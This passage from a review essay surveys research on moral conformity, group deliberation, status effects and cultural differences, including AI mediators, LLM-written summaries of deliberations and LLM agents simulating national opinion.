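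In *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2022) applied this design to moral dilemmas on video calls. They had 120 people judge whether to sacrifice someone for the greater good, either alone or in a Zoom meeting with strangers who had been told how to answer. People conformed overall, but when each dilemma was analysed separately, the effect appeared in only half of them. Seeing other people's ratings has some influence even without a meeting. In Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory's *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, 363 people rated moral decisions alone and again after seeing others' ratings, and they tended to shift towards the group.

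In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets gave people dilemmas like the footbridge case, along with invented figures on how earlier participants had answered. People conformed strongly when the majority seemed to favour the deontological answer, which follows a moral rule such as not killing, but very little when it seemed to favour the answer with the best consequences. Bostyn and Roets suggest that people don't want to look like someone who would sacrifice others. If so, showing raters each other's answers could favour a culture whose view sounds more principled, even if that view is no more common.

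That explanation assumes people changed their answers for strategic reasons. Hennig, Rebholz and Hütter point out that the experiment measured judgements only after people had seen the figures, so it couldn't directly measure whether anyone changed their mind.

It is also unclear how often people who conform change their private views. Keshmirian (2021), in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, cites two experiments with conflicting results. In one, people generally came to accept the group's judgement privately, while in the other they changed only their public answers, to suit an observer. A platform that lets raters see each other's labels would record higher agreement in both cases, but in the second the labels would show less about what the raters think than labels collected separately.

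### Groups of three at two conferences

Conformity experiments usually show people other people's answers without the reasons. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) let people argue. Their participants were audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires (3,288 after exclusions) and a TED conference in Vancouver (582). Each person privately rated how acceptable some controversial acts were, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. Groups of three then had up to two minutes per act to agree on a rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. In Buenos Aires, participants then gave private ratings again.

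Depending on the act, between 34% and 56% of people had rated it 0 or 10 before the discussion. Even so, the sample sizes in the statistical tests imply that the Buenos Aires groups reached agreement in about 73% of discussions. The organisers had told them that agreeing brought no advantage.

Groups whose ratings were further apart agreed less often. Among groups with the same range, symmetrical ones such as 0, 5 and 10 agreed more often than lopsided ones such as 0, 9 and 10. If the odd one out simply gave in to the other two, we would expect the lopsided groups to agree more often. Agreement was also more likely when the person in the middle was confident and the person who found the act least acceptable was unsure. Navajas and colleagues call the confident people in the middle "confident grays" and argue that they act as mediators.

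The evidence for mediation is fairly good but not conclusive. In groups that agreed, the first rating of the person at one extreme predicted the final rating of the person at the other extreme about half as strongly as that person's own first rating did. In groups that didn't agree, it predicted almost nothing. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign confident moderates to groups, and these moderates may differ from other people in ways the ratings don't show. The researchers also had 98 students rate the acts twice with no discussion in between. When they combined these students into imaginary groups, the symmetrical groups again converged slightly more than the others, so part of the effect of symmetry may be statistical.

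The agreed rating depended most on the middle person's view. If three people's ratings are 0, 5 and 10, this gives a compromise. If they are 0, 9 and 10, the agreed rating tends to be well above the average of 6.3 because the middle person is at 9, and the person at 0 loses most of their influence. The middle person therefore helps a minority only when their view falls between the minority's and the majority's.

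The effect on the whole audience differed from the effect on each group. The table shows the averages in Buenos Aires and the standard deviation of people's private ratings before and after.

| Act | Average before | Average agreed rating | Average after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incest between siblings | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Smothering a crying baby to save a family from soldiers | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
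| Abortion at 20 weeks | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Deleting an AI that asks to be spared | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

For three of the four acts, private opinions across the auditorium were slightly more spread out after the discussions than before. Many groups had agreed, but on different values. The discussions did change people's minds. Of those with extreme views, 45.5% changed them, compared with 12.8% of those who rated the acts twice without talking. Group averages moved towards the midpoint of the scale about as often as away from it (in 42.5% of discussions against 41%), but the moves towards it were larger (1.49 points against 1.11).

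### Verdicts that members don't share in private

A group can also agree on a judgement that none of its members would have made alone. Keshmirian and colleagues tested this in Munich with 73 people in 16 groups. Participants read 16 stories in which someone breaks a moral rule for the greater good. In one, a journalist finds that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, and hides the evidence to save a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Each person privately rated how acceptable each choice was, from 1 to 7. Each group then discussed eight of the stories, for up to three minutes per story, and agreed on a rating for each. Finally, everyone privately rated all 16 stories again.

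The groups were more accepting than their members. Discussion raised the odds of a more favourable rating by about 45%, so if half of the private ratings were above a given point on the scale, about 59% of the group ratings would be. When members rated privately again after the discussion, their ratings were almost identical to their first ones, and the evidence for no change was about 16 times as strong as the evidence for a change. A panel that worked this way could therefore be culturally biased by the definition used here, even if its members represented their country perfectly, because it could give a verdict that they reject.

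Keshmirian attributes the shift to lower stress. Breaking a moral rule feels bad, and sharing the decision may ease that feeling. In a second experiment, held online, groups were again more accepting, and people reported less anxiety during and after the discussion. This only partly supports the explanation, because if people were still calmer afterwards, it is harder to see why their private judgements returned to where they started.

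Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues*, however, reports two preregistered studies in which groups did not become more utilitarian. The studies used ten dilemmas, each with a rule-following option and one with better consequences, and people judged whether each option was acceptable and whether it was morally required. Compared with individuals, groups found both options more acceptable and less strongly required, a position that is presumably easier for everyone to agree on. Groups also moved towards their own majority, and their members' private judgements changed afterwards.

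This could explain the Munich result. In all 16 of Keshmirian's stories, the main character chose the option with the better consequences, and participants rated only that choice. If groups become more accepting of everything, they would look more utilitarian in such an experiment even if they weren't. Asking about both options, as Germar did, can distinguish general acceptance from a utilitarian shift.

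*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* found that groups made more utilitarian judgements than individuals. It used a statistical model to separate people's concern for consequences, their concern for moral norms, and their general reluctance to act. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but didn't differ in their concern for norms or their reluctance to act. That supports a real shift, but not the idea that being in a group makes people feel better about breaking rules. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) also found a utilitarian shift when language models discussed dilemmas in groups, which is hard to attribute to relief from human stress.

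Until researchers resolve this, a project that compares countries should use the same procedure in each. If raters in India discuss each item and raters in Britain judge alone, the Indian raters may seem more permissive only because they talked.

### Discussion within countries and between them

None of these experiments compared cultures, so they don't show directly what discussion does to a gap between countries. But their results suggest that the effect depends heavily on who talks to whom. Suppose 30% of raters in country A and 80% in country C call an act unacceptable, as in the first example. The raters form groups of three, and everyone adopts their group's majority view, which for a yes-or-no question is also the view of the person in the middle.

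| Groups | A: "unacceptable" | C: "unacceptable" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Everyone talks to compatriots | 22% | 90% | 68 points |
| Equal numbers from A and C, mixed at random | 45% | 70% | 25 points |

When people discuss their judgements only with compatriots, each country moves further towards its own majority view, and the gap between countries widens by more than a third. Discussion in groups of mixed nationality halves the gap. These figures exaggerate both effects because real people don't always give in to a majority, but the direction of each effect should hold wherever groups move towards the view that most of their members already had.

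This affects how to interpret the largest international experiments, two "community forums" held by Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 2022 forum, on bullying in virtual reality, had more than 6,000 participants from 32 countries. The 2023 forum, on AI chatbots, had participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants gave their opinions before and after discussing the issues in small online groups. Each group needed a common language, so most participants presumably heard mainly from people in their own country or region.

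An overall change of opinion in such a forum doesn't show whether countries came closer together. If support for a rule rises from 30% to 40% in one country and from 80% to 90% in another, the gap is still 50 points. A proper test would compare the gaps before and after deliberation, and do the same for a control group that didn't deliberate. Even if the gaps shrank, the cause might be the briefing materials that everyone read rather than what people learned from those in other countries.

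Testing whether minorities moved further than majorities requires a separate calculation within each group, because a national average can stay the same while a minority moves towards the majority and a few members of the majority move the other way. The comparison should also include the group's average, to show whether the two sides met at a point that reflects their relative sizes.

### Do cultures differ in how they use advice?

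Mixed groups could also favour the culture whose members are less willing to listen. Suppose two people give ratings of 2 and 8, then the first moves 10% of the way towards the other's rating and the second moves 40%. They end at 2.6 and 5.6, and their average falls from 5 to 4.1, although neither had a better argument.

Willingness to take advice seems to vary across cultures, but less than stereotypes suggest. In a study published in 2025, Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked more than 3,500 adults in 12 countries how they would prefer to make everyday decisions. Across societies, the most common preference was to rely on one's own intuition or reasoning, ahead of asking friends or following a crowd. This preference was stronger in societies and individuals that value independence. However, people who say they trust their own judgement may still follow a group in practice.

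In a 2015 study in Denmark, Iran and China, Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues had pairs of people judge what they saw on a screen and then decide whose answer to use when they disagreed. In all three countries, people gave their partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, even when one of them was clearly better at the task. Because the better partner gave the other's opinion too much weight and the worse partner gave it too little, the pairs were less accurate than they could have been.

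The same habit of giving each person equal weight might be an advantage for value judgements. It is a reasonable default if nobody can establish who is the better judge of an insult, though it would still favour the larger group on an unbalanced panel. The study is only weak evidence that people from these countries would treat each other as equals when arguing about blasphemy in a group, because its participants judged dots or patterns with one partner.

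### Status in deliberation

Critics of deliberation doubt that participants have equal influence. In the 1990s, the political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young argued that deliberation rewards people who can argue calmly, formally and in general terms, and that this ability depends heavily on education and social position. Someone who tells a personal story may have an equally good point but persuade fewer people. The objection is stronger for discussions between cultures, where some participants may be speaking a second language or come from places where open disagreement is rude.

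Several findings support the critics. In Europolis, a Deliberative Poll that brought together citizens of different European countries, working-class participants scored lower on a standard index of the quality of speech. They justified their views, but lost points mainly because they didn't mention the global economy. The researchers treated mentions of it as a sign of concern for the common good, so the low scores may reflect the design of the index as much as the quality of the speech. Macartan Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2006 that well-educated group leaders strongly influenced less educated participants in public discussions in sub-Saharan Africa. Christopher Karpowitz and colleagues found in 2024 that jurors of colour changed their opinions more often than White jurors, which altered verdicts. The effect on verdicts matters more than the number of jurors who changed their opinions,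 since members of a minority may change theirs more often simply because they meet more people who disagree.

Defenders reply that people who talk more don't necessarily win. In May 2021, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online Deliberative Poll in which more than 600 young Americans discussed electoral reform, a climate programme and economic inequality. After adjusting for race and education, men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke 22% longer than others on the first day and 27% longer on the second.

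But opinion didn't consistently follow the people who spoke most. Groups moved towards the initial views of their more socially advantaged members in 48–58% of cases, depending on how advantage is defined, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The distance between participants' views and those of the most expressive members had a detectable overall effect on only two of eight proposals, and the two effects were in opposite directions. Less educated participants responded more strongly to this distance on some proposals, but not always by moving towards the expressive members' views.

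The format may partly explain the result. Participants had briefing materials, expert speakers and software that managed turns to speak, which ordinary arguments lack. They were also all young Americans, mostly from colleges, so the differences in status were probably smaller than in a panel that includes a London lawyer and a Kenyan farmer. The count also does not measure how far each group moved, so a few large moves towards advantaged members could be hidden among many small ones in the other direction.

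### An AI mediator

Software can replace some of the parts of a group discussion that let confident speakers dominate. In the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, participants write their opinions instead of competing for time to speak. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. Members then criticise the chosen statement in writing, and the system revises it.

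According to *Agora* (2026), participants often preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and found them clearer, more informative and more impartial. Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority, but that support for the majority's position rose after the process.

So minority views survived better in the text than in people's positions. A statement such as "most of us support the policy, but it should include an exemption for religious schools" preserves a minority's concern and may even change what happens to its members, but merely mentioning their objection does not change what happens to them. It is still unclear how the machine treats a cultural minority, because the participants lived in Britain and the groups formed around opinions on British public issues. The predicted rankings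 could also be less accurate for people who resemble few others in the training data, as simulated raters are for smaller communities in Singapore.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that AI systems that facilitate deliberation may produce consensus too early. It argues that they should support constructive disagreement and represent minority views faithfully, though this may go against what users seem to want, which is often to be validated and to avoid conflict.

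### Summaries of what people said

When thousands of people take part in a deliberation, nobody can read everything, so policymakers rely on summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models write them. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions, and 4,500 ratings from other Americans, who gave their own opinion before judging a summary. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

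To study people with minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They also asked people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, summaries represented those who said yes less well than they represented everyone else, by up to 0.08 depending on the model. On AI, the gap was about 0.02. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores on the main benchmark.

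People can be wrong about whether they hold a minority opinion. One person who said they did had written only that it was too early to judge the tariffs, a view many others shared. The researchers therefore also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as the view that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. Summaries represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two methods identified mostly different people. When the researchers chose opinions at random, the difference was at most 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the gaps.

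The scoring model might explain part of them. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, though this was much better than the general-purpose language models achieved. A model that has seen few unusual opinions in training may also be worse at recognising them in a summary. Some loss is unavoidable, since a page of text can't contain 1,000 distinct views. The results are only indirect evidence about cultural minorities, because all the participants were American and the researchers defined minorities by opinion.

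Collecting more opinions doesn't solve the problem. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites evidence that summaries also depend on the order in which a model reads contributions, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order.

If a summary leaves out a minority's view, readers may not know that anyone disagreed, whereas a vote count would show the minority's share. Publishing the number of people who hold each position alongside the summary, as Polis does for votes, would make such omissions easier to notice.

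### AI agents that deliberate for people

*Habermolt* (2026) presents a public platform on which an AI agent interviews each user, then takes part in discussions while the user is away. Users can inspect and correct what the agent produces. This could help people who lack the time or confidence to join in themselves, as long as their agent doesn't drift towards the other agents' views.

In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents to answer 223 World Values Survey questions as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The agents' answers differed less between countries than real people's answers did, even before the agents had seen each other's answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average distance between the five countries' real majority answers was 44, compared with 36 between the agents for the best of 18 models and 20 for the worst.

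Xu and colleagues then showed each agent the other four agents' answers and asked again. All the systems they tested became less diverse, by 1.27 points on average, and none returned to its original level over five rounds. The agents' answers generally came slightly closer to those of the countries they represented, though, so a developer who checked only that match would have missed the loss of diversity.

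The loss from interaction is small compared with the 8 to 24 points missing at the start. These agents also had no individual user to represent and saw only answers, not arguments. An agent that has interviewed a particular Nigerian might hold its position better than one told only to answer as a Nigerian, but that needs testing.

### Does talking to an AI help people understand another culture?

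Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails*, tested whether a chatbot can increase empathy between cultures. The participants were 316 people in the United States and 289 in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua. Each person spent 10 to 15 rounds discussing a subject such as abortion or genetically modified food with a chatbot in their own language. One chatbot presented the arguments that different people in the participant's own country make for and against, a second did the same for another country, and a third stubbornly defended one side. Participants answered a questionnaire about intercultural empathy before and after the discussion.

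The benefit for Americans was indirect. Those who talked to the balanced chatbot from another culture reacted more positively during the conversation, and people who reacted more positively showed more empathy afterwards. This indirect effect was estimated at 0.038 (confidence interval 0.003 to 0.073). There was a similar indirect effect through satisfaction with the chatbot. Neither effect was significant for Latin Americans.

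This is a weaker claim than saying that the chatbot made Americans more empathetic, because the researchers assigned chatbots at random but couldn't assign people's enjoyment of them. People who are open to other cultures may enjoy such a conversation more and also gain more from it. It is also uncertain whether Americans and Latin Americans differed. The estimate for Latin Americans through positive reactions was 0.013, which differs from the American figure by 0.025, only slightly more than the difference's standard error of about 0.022.

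Participants' comments help explain what went wrong. Latin Americans were more likely than Americans to call the chatbot disrespectful, whichever version they used, and more likely to find it ignorant of their culture. A Brazilian compared its answers on genetically modified food to an essay for the national school exam. A Colombian wanted more information about farmers' incomes and their access to foreign markets. The chatbot had instructions to present views from the participant's country, and it did so in fluent Spanish or Portuguese. But Villanueva and colleagues note that only about 5% of the training data for such models is in languages other than English.

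Such a chatbot could do harm as a go-between, even if both sides enjoyed talking to it. An American who learns about Colombian opinion from a model that Colombians find uninformed may come away with more sympathy for Colombians but a mistaken idea of what they think. A questionnaire about empathy wouldn't reveal the mistake, but researchers could find it by asking the American to predict how Colombians would judge particular acts and comparing the predictions with Colombians' own answers.
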